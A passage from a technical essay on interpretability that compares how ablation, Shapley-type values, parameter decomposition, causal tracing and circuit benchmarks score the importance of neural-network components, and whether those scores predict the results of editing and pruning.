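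Information gain is a better example of a score that isn't causal. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, October 2026) compared it with ablation in five language models. The models had to copy a website's domain name or IP address from a short record in the prompt. Kadir and colleagues first used ablation to find heads that mattered for this task, then ranked the individual numbers in those heads' outputs, which they call neurons.

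Their ablation score is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer when a neuron is set to zero. Their information-gain score leaves the network alone and measures how well the neuron's value distinguishes retrieval prompts from arithmetic questions:

information gain = H(kind of prompt) − H(kind of prompt, given the neuron's range)

H is uncertainty in bits, and the range is one of eight that divide up the neuron's values. If half the prompts are of each kind, a neuron that separates them perfectly scores 1 bit, even if no later component uses its value and the neuron has no effect on the output.

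The two methods chose the same top neuron in one of the five models, different neurons in the same head in three, and neurons in different heads in the other. In Qwen3-8B, a detector that used only the neuron ranked highest by ablation recognised retrieval prompts with 54 per cent accuracy, while one that used the whole head reached 99.5 per cent. A neuron can therefore affect the answer more than its neighbours do and still be a poor indicator of what the model is doing.

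The study ran once per model and considered only neurons in heads that ablation had already selected. It reports only the top neuron from each ranking, and a small difference in scores could decide which neuron ranks first. Even so, the definitions alone show that the two scores can differ without either being a bad measurement, since one measures the effect of a change and the other what an observer could learn.

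Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (March 2026), take the opposite view to *reward-lens* and call a unit's contribution "a direct causal measure". The disagreement is partly verbal, because they calculate something different. Their method, CODEC, uses integrated gradients to divide an image classifier's score for its top class among the units in one layer. The gradients pass through all the later layers, so a unit's contribution includes how those layers respond to it as well as what it writes directly into the output.

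Melander and colleagues then use CODEC to look for groups of units that tend to contribute together. They add up the contributions within each channel, a set of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. They train a sparse autoencoder to describe these totals as combinations of a few recurring patterns, called modes. A channel can be highly active and still lower the score for a class, so a mode based on contributions can differ from one based on activity.

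To test the modes, they found the mode most closely associated with each of 1,000 image classes and removed its most heavily weighted channels from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Removing channels chosen from contribution modes reduced accuracy on the chosen class more efficiently than removing channels chosen from activity modes. For the black widow spider class, removing 2 per cent of the channels, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy but left other classes largely unaffected. In a vision transformer, contribution modes again did better than activity modes, but ablation was less effective overall than in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50.

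These experiments are good evidence that the contributions identify groups of channels that matter for a class. They don't show that each channel's contribution equals the effect of removing it, because Melander and colleagues removed the channels in groups. It is reasonable to call what they measure "causal", but an engineer can't tell from that word which intervention's effect can be predicted from a contribution.

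The total effect doesn't predict every intervention either. If an engineer has already deleted E and fixed its value at 0, removing D lowers the output from 2 to 0. D's direct contribution predicts this drop, but its total effect of −2 might lead her to classify D as suppressing the output.

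## How the network is divided into components

Every score so far starts from a list of components, and a different list can change a component's score even when the component itself stays the same. Suppose B in the running example has two parts, B₁ and B₂, and either can do everything B did. B might be an attention head that writes a signal twice as strong as later layers need, so half of it is enough. A and C haven't changed, and every row of the original table still holds. But A, B₁ and B₂ can now each supply the 5, and whichever comes first in an order gets credit for it, so each has a Shapley value of 5/3. A's score has fallen from 2.5 to 1.67, below C's 2, only because the researcher listed B as two items.

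How far A's score moves, and in which direction, depends on how B's parts combine:

| How the researcher lists B | A | B, or its parts together | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Two parts, either one enough | 1.67 | 3.33 | 2 |
| Two parts, each supplying half of B's effect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Two parts, both needed | 3.33 | 1.67 | 2 |

Some other scores don't have this problem. A's removal effect starts from a run with all of B active and its restoration effect from a run with none of B active, so they stay at 0 and 5 however finely the researcher divides B. Integrated gradients moves all of B's activations together along a straight path, so A's score is the same whether the researcher counts B as one component or two. The Shapley value changes because it also uses settings in which only part of B is active, and splitting B creates more of these. The Banzhaf index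 uses such settings too, and A's score falls from 2.5 to 1.25 when B is split into two parts and either part is enough.

### Listing sources of income

Economists who study income inequality met the same problem in dividing total inequality among wages, profits, benefits and other sources. In 1982 Anthony Shorrocks proposed that a source's contribution should not depend on how many other sources the analyst distinguishes. *Inequality decomposition values* (Chantreuil and Trannoy, 2011) shows that the Shapley value violates this requirement. In its example, three people receive wages, capital income and social allowances, and the measure is the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income. For the same set of incomes, wages account for about 24 per cent of the inequality when the analyst lists all three sources, and about 45 per cent when she combines the other two.

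The same conflict arises under any rule that makes the scores sum to the total, gives interchangeable components equal scores, and gives C its 2. Such a rule must give A half of the remaining 5 when B is listed as one component, but only a third when B is split into two parts that are each sufficient. A's score therefore depends on how the researcher lists B.

Shorrocks found a rule for dividing income inequality among sources that treats sources alike, gives shares that add up to the total, and leaves a source's share unchanged when another source is split. A source's share is its covariance with total income divided by the variance of total income. This works because incomes add, so two halves of a wage can't each equal the whole wage. Direct contributions to a logit also add and stay the same when another component is split, but the effects of A and B don't add. Even for incomes, Chantreuil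 and Trannoy find Shorrocks's result "a bit disturbing", because it gives the same percentages for every index of inequality. They would expect a source that goes mainly to the very rich to have a larger share under the variance than under the Gini index, because the variance is more sensitive to differences among the very rich.

They recommend a version of the Shapley value that Guillermo Owen published in 1977. The researcher first sorts the components into groups, then averages only over orders in which each group's members are consecutive. If B₁ and B₂ form a group, A comes either before both or after both, so its score returns to 2.5, and B₁ and B₂ get 1.25 each. A group's total is always what it would get as a single component, so dividing it further doesn't change the scores of components outside it.

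In another of Chantreuil and Trannoy's examples, labour and capital income form one group, market income, and two welfare benefits form the other. Labour income has a negative Owen value, −0.043, because on balance labour income offsets inequality from the other sources. Merging the two benefits leaves this value unchanged but changes labour income's ordinary Shapley value from −0.057 to −0.014. However, the Owen value of labour income still depends on how the analyst divides market income.

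She also has to choose the groups. Grouping components by location in the network would put B₁ and B₂ together, which gives A 2.5. Grouping them by function might put A, B₁ and B₂ together, since all three supply the same thing, and A would then get 5/3 again. Owen's formula works equally well with either grouping.

### Learning the parts and their importance together

A researcher could try to get the list from the network itself. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, released in June 2025, describes a method that divides up the weights and estimates the importance of the pieces in one training process:

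1. Write each table of weights W as a sum of simpler tables, called subcomponents: W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … Each subcomponent responds to one pattern, v, in the incoming activations and writes one pattern, u. There can be more subcomponents than W has rows or columns.
2. For each input, use a small extra network to predict each subcomponent's causal importance, g, between 0 and 1.
3. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, and multiply the subcomponent by the mask m = g + (1 − g)r, which always lies between g and 1.
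4. Run the network with these masked weights and penalise any change in its output.
5. Penalise importance too, by adding up gᵖ over all the subcomponents, where p is a positive number.
6. Penalise any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance predictions together to minimize the weighted sum of these penalties. Without step 5, training could set every importance to 1 and never test anything, and without step 4, it could set every importance to 0.

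The extra network has to predict importance because nobody can test every combination of masks. The number it predicts limits how much of a component can be deleted, but doesn't measure the component's effect. This kind of importance therefore doesn't rank A and C in the running example, since both could have an importance of 1 although A can supply 5 and C only 2.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method's 2026 successor, points out that masking weights avoids having to choose a replacement value for activations. But shrinking a piece of the weights towards zero is also a choice. A component that adds 4 on every input would count as fully important under masking, as it does under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. The paper's study of how a model closes an angled bracket seems to include a real case. One subcomponent in the last attention layer appears mainly to set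 the typical size of the activations, and removing it essentially destroys the prediction. Removing all the layer's other output subcomponents in the same circuit only lowers the probability of the bracket from 0.547 to 0.498.

### Requiring every subset to work

Both methods require unimportant components to be removable in any combination. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, this means that on a given input, every subset of components that includes all the important ones must be sufficient to produce the output.

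This is stricter than requiring the network to work when all the unimportant components are removed together. If one component adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3. Both components are therefore important under the stricter requirement, though they could count as unimportant under the weaker one.

The stricter rule is meant to exclude fake explanations. Someone could invent a separate component for each training input, design it to reproduce the network's output on that input, and call only that component important there. These components would pass the weaker test perfectly, but they would be just a lookup table and wouldn't explain how the network works. They fail the stricter test because components invented for other inputs may also be active, and they would interfere.

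Random masks can miss violations of the rule. Suppose ten interchangeable components, instead of two, could each supply the 5, and the method gave all ten an importance of 0. If the "or" extends smoothly to partly active components, as in the running example's formula, random masks would lower the output by 5 × (1/2)¹⁰ on average, or about 0.005. Removing all ten would lower it by 5. The 2026 method therefore also searches for the most harmful masks, adjusting them step by step.

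The researchers applied this method to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. They divided 24 weight tables into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 of these (about 2 per cent) had an importance above zero at each position in a text. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71 (lower is better). The loss was 2.84 with random masks, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important subcomponents, depending on the cutoff. The gap between the original model and the important subcomponents alone is sizeable, since the original had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training.

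The search for harmful masks found much larger failures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. Removing certain sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the output drastically, so a subcomponent with an importance of 0 in this decomposition isn't always safe to remove along with others that score 0.

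The researchers would like more robustness than this, but they think complete robustness is too strict a requirement. A network may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, most of which normally cancels out. An unrestricted search could remove only the circuits whose noise is negative, leaving the positive noise to add up to a large error. The researchers suggest requiring robustness only to the removals people are likely to make. This is sensible, but it makes a component's importance depend partly on what people plan to do with the network.

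### Two answers for A and B

In the running example, the rule allows A and C to be the important components, because the output is 7 for both subsets that include them, {A, C} and {A, B, C}. The rule also allows B and C, because the output for {B, C} is 7 too. A and B can't both be unimportant, because C alone gives only 2, but the rule doesn't determine which of them is important.

The penalties don't break the tie either. If A and B have importances g_A and g_B, the worst permitted masks lower the output by

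5(1 − g_A)(1 − g_B),

which is 0 if either importance is 1. The importance penalty for the pair is 1 whether the method chooses A or B. It could also give each an importance of 0.5, which costs 0.5 when p is 2 but about 1.5 when p is 0.4, and the worst fall in output is then 1.25. The 2026 method lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training, so it might begin by sharing the importance and end by picking one of the two, perhaps because of small differences in how training began.

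That method has another penalty, meant to separate unrelated jobs that have ended up in one subcomponent. The penalty on each subcomponent is roughly proportional to n log₂(1 + n), where n is the sum of its importances over a batch of inputs. This grows slightly faster than n. Suppose either of two subcomponents, A or B, is enough on each of four inputs. The formula gives 4 log₂ 5, or about 9.3, if A is chosen every time, but a total of about 6.3 if each is chosen twice. The penalty therefore favours using both, even if the four inputs are alike.

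It can also favour one of them for reasons unrelated to the input in question. Suppose A is needed on four inputs where B is inactive, and either would do on two more. The total is 16.8 if A is chosen on those two and 12.5 if B is chosen. B would then be important on the last two inputs because A is already important elsewhere, although A and B do exactly the same thing on those two.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* recognises that a subcomponent can be important by its definition even if self-repair keeps the output the same when it is removed. If the method chose A, A would be such a case, with an importance of 1 and a removal effect of 0. But *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* says that removing a subcomponent with an importance of 1 should change the output, and removing A doesn't while B is active. The two descriptions are consistent only if the second assumes that B may already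 have been removed, which the masks allow once the method has rated B unimportant. A's importance then depends on how the method rated B.

The discussion so far treats A and B as fixed, but the method can also change how it divides them. If they respond to the same pattern in the same weight matrix, a single subcomponent can contain both, so the method doesn't have to choose between them.

### Natural parts

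A realist can reply that the trouble with B₁ and B₂ comes from dividing the network in the wrong place. A physiologist scores the heart as one organ, even though someone could list its two halves separately. If a network also has natural parts, there is a correct list of components, and scores for those components are better than scores for arbitrary pieces.

Allowing a decomposition method too many parts doesn't necessarily make it find too many. The best evidence for this comes from small networks whose parts the researchers knew in advance. One of them compresses five input features into two dimensions, using a separate column of weights for each feature. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, the method had 20 subcomponents available and used five, each pointing in almost exactly the same direction as one of the columns. The other 15 had negligible weights. When the researchers added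 a layer that passed both dimensions on unchanged, the method used two subcomponents for it.

In the 67-million-parameter model, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even when the method had eight times as many available. For transcoders, which imitate a network's layers with a large set of rarely active units, the number in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. Many units in a small transcoder (57 per cent in one comparison) had more than one close match in a larger one, which suggests that the larger one had split them. The corresponding figure for subcomponents was 2.7 per cent.

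That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also reports that subcomponents from runs of different sizes have low similarity to one another. A subcomponent with no match in another run can't have two matches, so the figure may be low partly because the runs produced different parts. A stable number of parts therefore doesn't show that the runs produced the same parts. The similarity comparison looked only at the patterns that subcomponents write, in one kind of weight table, so it doesn't show that the runs differed in every respect.

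If this method finds natural parts, then attention heads often are not natural parts themselves. In the second attention layer, two subcomponents work together to direct attention to recent words, and both have weights in several heads. Removing one of them greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing most of the other subcomponents of its kind had little effect. A score for a single head would then cover part of this mechanism and parts of others, so a realist would have to discount many published head scores.

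In some toy networks, the method doesn't find definite parts. In one network with 100 input features, it divided a table of weights into 50 subcomponents that are all active on every input. Only their sum matters, so many other sets of 50 would work equally well, and a score for any one subcomponent would mean little. An earlier method had split the same table into about 100 parts, one per feature. The researchers think this was a mistake from a badly chosen setting. But the newer method produced a similar split when they made the importance penalty too strong. They later found that a technical change to the masks largely prevented this split. The results for two larger toy networks varied with the random starting point.

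A realist can also argue that the importance penalty discourages artificial splitting. Splitting an important subcomponent into two pieces that are both needed for the output doubles the penalty, because each piece has an importance near 1. But this argument doesn't apply to B₁ and B₂. Either piece is enough, so only one of them has to be important on any input, and the penalty stays at 1. The 2026 method's extra penalty would even reward the split, because B₁ and B₂ could be important on different inputs.

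Subcomponents are only the smallest pieces, and a natural part might consist of several that work together across layers. The 2026 method groups them by balancing a short description of what happens on each input against a short description of the whole dataset, using a number α to set the balance. For two subcomponents that are important equally often, it merges them if roughly

α < [q/(1 − q)] × ½ log₂ k,

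where q is the chance that one is important when the other is, and k is the number of groups. With 10,000 groups and q at 0.5, the right-hand side is 6.6. The two would then be one part if α is 5 and two parts if α is 10. The researchers didn't tune α carefully, and they mostly studied the subcomponents one by one.

The researchers themselves are fairly cautious about realism. They say that they have no general measure of how simple a part is, and that one would first have to accept that a full-sized network has such mechanisms. They also suggest that a future version could give shorter or longer lists of important parts, depending on how much accuracy the user wants. Independent tests on other networks would be especially useful, since largely the same people developed both methods and ran these tests. So far, there is good evidence that some small networks have natural parts and suggestive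 evidence that language models do.

Even with a complete list of natural parts, we would still have to decide how to divide the effects of their interactions among them. In the bracket example, two of the subcomponents that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found each raise the probability of the closing bracket. Removing the first lowers it from 0.547 to 0.158, removing the second lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The separate falls sum to 0.69, but the joint fall is only 0.50, so their effects partly overlap. In the same way, showing that B is naturally one component would rule out the score of 5/3 that A got when B was split, but A could still score 0, 2.5 or 5, depending on how the interaction is divided.

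## Whether importance scores predict the results of editing and pruning

An engineer who wants to edit or shrink a model may not care how to divide an interaction among components in principle. She can test which importance score best predicts how the altered model will behave, and use that one. On this view, the right score depends on the purpose. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 2023, and an early one gave importance scores very little support.

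### Locating a fact and changing it

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues published causal tracing, a method for finding where a language model recalls a fact. In one example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.92. Adding noise to "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The tracing effect is how much of the probability returns when the researcher restores the clean activations at one word in a few neighbouring layers, as in Zhang and Nanda's noise experiments. On average, the effects for MLP layers were largest in the early-to-middle layers, so Meng and colleagues designed ROME, an editing method that changes a fact by adjusting the weights of one MLP layer in that range.

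Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing shows where to edit each individual fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They then used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers. They measured success by

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

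where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means the edited model is certain of it.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score after editing was −0.13. It should have been positive if tracing had located the right weights. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

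ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to paraphrases. They also tested other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most useful for forcing the right answer out of a prompt with a noisy subject, a task that hardly anyone needs to do but that most resembles tracing itself.

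Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override what other layers have contributed. This can also happen in the running example, where setting c to −1.5 lowers the output from 7 to 2, just as removing A and B would, although C plays no part in the "or". They also conclude that tracing shows where a run carries information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights would best alter the answer.

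Tracing's average over many facts pointed to a region where edits work well, but its score for a single fact failed as a guide to editing that fact. In line with this, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts have the same best editing layer, and that existing ways of choosing a layer fail to find it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give stronger evidence that edits can override what a component normally does. They started with the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, whose activations best distinguished truthful answers from false ones. Pushing these heads' activations in a fixed direction made the model more truthful, while doing the same to random heads often had no noticeable effect. They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads often did as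 well as the chosen ones, and about as well as retraining the whole model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, though none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false.

The chosen heads had looked special mainly because the first kind of edit suited them, though they kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. A successful edit therefore shows that a component can control a behaviour, but this is weak evidence that it normally does.

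Some later results are more favorable to importance scores. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues, against Hase and colleagues, that whether locating a fact helps with editing it depends on the method used to locate it. Some methods select components with large direct effects on the logits. These components often only turn a fact the model has already recalled into an answer. Editing them could fail when the question took a different form, and retraining could bring the fact back. Edits to the components that first supply the fact were more robust. A measure of direct effect can therefore correctly identify the components that write the answer and still be a poor guide to where to edit.

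*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by causal tracing with editing the last three layers of Gemma 3. The layers chosen by tracing gave better results on four of five measures. One test of generalisation rose from 70.9 to 75.0, but the other three gains were under half a point. The last three layers are also a weak baseline if the best place to edit is usually earlier.

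Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing, a gradient score and knocking out MLP layers all pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name. Editing also worked best at that token, but the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the ones that tracing had found. Although the three methods agreed, Park and Jo still had to choose the layers by testing edits.

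### Three decisions in pruning a reasoning model

Pruning ought to be an easier test, because deleting a component is much closer to ablating it than rewriting a fact is. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied four small models that write out their reasoning before answering. Mishra scored each attention head by how much mean ablation raised the model's prediction loss. Anyone using such a score has to decide

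1. which tokens to measure the loss on,
2. how large a component to score, and
3. whether to count a component's importance for reasoning in particular or its raw importance.

The loss on the final answer provides very little signal for ranking the heads. These models usually state the answer during their reasoning, so it is almost certain by the time they write it out formally, and the average loss on the answer tokens was at most 0.004. Mishra compared ranking heads by this loss with ranking them by the loss on the reasoning tokens. The test removed 12 to 15 per cent of each model's heads, about the point where accuracy on school mathematics problems falls to half its original level.

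| Model | Accuracy lost by scoring answers instead of reasoning (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The larger models had only three repetitions instead of five, and their intervals are too wide to show which score is better. For the smaller models, the experiment shows that one score is much better than the other for this job. Ranking heads by the size of their weights did even worse, leaving one of the smaller models with an accuracy of about 1 per cent.

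The near-certainty of the answers probably isn't the whole explanation. Mishra also scored the answer tokens with the reasoning deleted from the prompt, which makes the answer hard to predict and gives the loss plenty of room to change. Pruning by this score was just as bad (27.6 and 35.9 points worse than scoring the reasoning). A simpler explanation is that the model must reason to solve the problems, and only the loss on reasoning tokens measures whether a head helps with that.

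The engineer must also decide how to judge the pruned model. In the larger Qwen model, pruning by the answer-token score gave lower accuracy but a lower loss on the reasoning tokens than pruning by the other score. The accuracy difference could be due to chance. Even if it is, the goal of shrinking the model with the least harm isn't well defined until the engineer chooses a measure of harm.

Mishra scored the importance of MLP neurons on two separate halves of the data and compared the rankings. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30, and 0.781 for groups of about 100. A typical neuron's effect on the loss was 0.000024, smaller than the 0.0001 change caused by a disturbance the size of a rounding error. A ranking of single neurons would therefore be almost entirely noise, at least in the low-precision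 number format that Mishra used.

Mishra says that single-neuron effects cancel out. Removing a whole group of 100 neurons raised the loss for 45 of 50 groups, but the sum of the neurons' separate effects was negative for all 50. Cancellation alone can't explain this difference in sign, because effects of +3 and −2 would still sum to the group's effect of +1. Either the neurons interact, as A and B do, or the errors in measuring such tiny effects tend to be in the same direction.

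For the third decision, Mishra tried to isolate what matters for reasoning by subtracting each component's importance on matched text without reasoning from its raw importance on reasoning text. Removing the top 1 per cent of neurons by the subtracted score raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1 per cent by raw importance and less than 0.09 for random neurons. Mishra concludes that it is better to protect the neurons with high raw importance. That is reasonable if the aim is to preserve reasoning, but the comparison favours the raw score because it measures the same loss as the test. Disabling a model's reasoning without affecting its other abilities would require a different test.

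### What counts as finding a circuit

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares many methods on the same tasks. A method scores a model's components or connections, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1 per cent, then the top 0.2 per cent, and so on up to the whole model. Everything else gets its value from a contrasting prompt. For each circuit, *MIB* calculates

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept)),

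where m is the difference between the logits of the right answer and the contrasting prompt's answer. Two summaries then count as success. The circuit performance ratio, or CPR, is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance, or CMD, is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, and lower is better.

Suppose one component adds 10 to the logit difference and another subtracts 4, so the full model's value is 6. A circuit with only the first component has a faithfulness of 10/6, or 1.67. This raises its CPR because the circuit does the task better than the model, but it also counts as an error of 0.67 on CMD. *MIB* treats both metrics as valid, CPR for finding what helps with a task and CMD for explaining everything the model does.

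In the original 2025 results, a gradient method called EAP-IG-inputs did best on average by both measures. Later that year, three teams entered eight new methods in a public competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that a combination of several existing scores did best on CPR, while a method that discards connections with inconsistent effects did especially well on CMD. They conclude that there is no clear winner. The scores on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B show how far the order can change:

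| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of whole components, with integrated gradients | 1.87 | 0.33 |
| Discarding inconsistent connections | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.05 | 0.14 |
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.09 |

EAP is last on CPR and first on CMD. This task has only 50 test questions, so small differences mean little. The two columns must come from different circuits, because an average faithfulness of 1.87 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 0.87, and the table gives 0.33. Perhaps the benchmark selected circuits using the most positive scores for CPR and the largest absolute scores for CMD.

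In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* led the public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns its scores by gradient descent. Each training step picks a random circuit size, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring components, and adjusts the scores so that the resulting circuit does better on the task. An exact copy of the model at every size would get a CPR of 1, so an average of 5.6 means that the circuits' outputs favor the right answer far more strongly than the model's do.

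The paper that introduced the method makes a related criticism of CPR and adds that large circuits dominate it. The paper proposes a measure called compactness, which is based on how often a circuit still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. Plain integrated gradients sometimes scores slightly better than the method on compactness. A version of the method trained more on small circuits scores better than integrated gradients, but its CPR is somewhat worse.

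### Why the best score for a task need not measure importance

In *MIB*, calculating each connection's effect exactly does not always give the best circuit. On the Mary-and-John task, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small, the best among the original methods. In Qwen-2.5 its CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.72 for a random choice. *MIB* used fewer prompts for exact patching because the method is slow, which may explain part of the gap. *MIB* also suggests that the effects of replacing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of replacing many together.

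The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose an engineer wants to keep one component, or two, and get the highest possible output:

| Number kept | Best choice | Highest removal effects | Highest restoration effects or Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B, output 5 | C, output 2 | A or B, output 5 |
| 2 | C with A or B, output 7 | C with A or B, output 7 | A and B, output 5 |

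Neither ranking is best at both sizes. The best order is A, C, B or, equally, B, C, A. Both orders put A and B at opposite ends, although A and B do exactly the same thing. A method that satisfies Shapley's symmetry condition must give A and B the same score, so it can only produce one of these orders if it also gives C that score and the ties happen to be broken the right way.

An engineer who wants small circuits should still use the order A, C, B. But B comes last only because A is already in the circuit, so its position doesn't show that it matters less than A. A score's success in a task is good evidence that it is useful for that task and similar ones. It can't show that the score measures importance as such, because even the best ranking for a task can treat identical components differently.

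### How often the scores agree

The choice of score matters much more when different scores pick different components. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods for scoring input features on four benchmarks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that they found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. It also argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same output, baseline and path.

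More recent measurements on components show both high and low agreement. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching with full patching of heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods shared 95 per cent of their top 20 heads, 90 per cent of their top 50 and 91 per cent of their top 150, but their rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), several methods each selected 30 per cent of the rows in a model's weight tables. Attribution methods had overlaps of 0.63 to 0.68, using the same calculation as Méloux and colleagues used for circuits. Any two of these methods therefore shared roughly four fifths of their rows, compared with about 30 per cent for random selections. Overlaps between simpler scores, such as the size of the weights, varied more, from 0.37 to 0.72.

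The lower figures mostly come from scores that measure different things. When Mishra changed only the tokens used, from the final answer to the reasoning, the two sets of head rankings had correlations of 0.12 to 0.35. In the *reward-lens* study, direct contributions and patching effects were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. But methods with the same aim can also agree poorly, as did the two fast ones that Li and Subramani compared. The type of component may matter as well. In *Matryoshka attribution*, the methods that did poorly on the benchmark disagreed with its ranking mainly about MLP blocks rather than attention heads.

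With an overlap of 95 per cent, it hardly matters whether a researcher uses attribution patching or full patching to decide which heads to study first. But she cannot use the overlap to choose between A's scores of 0 and 5, because two accurate estimates would agree on 0 if they measured the effect of removing A, and on 5 if they measured the effect of restoring it.

Pruning depends on the lower part of the ranking, where an engineer looks for heads to delete. The two kinds of patching agree so well about the top heads that most of their disagreement must be about these lower ones. Mixing up two heads with effects near zero usually does little harm, unless the engineer deletes two heads that back each other up, as A and B do.
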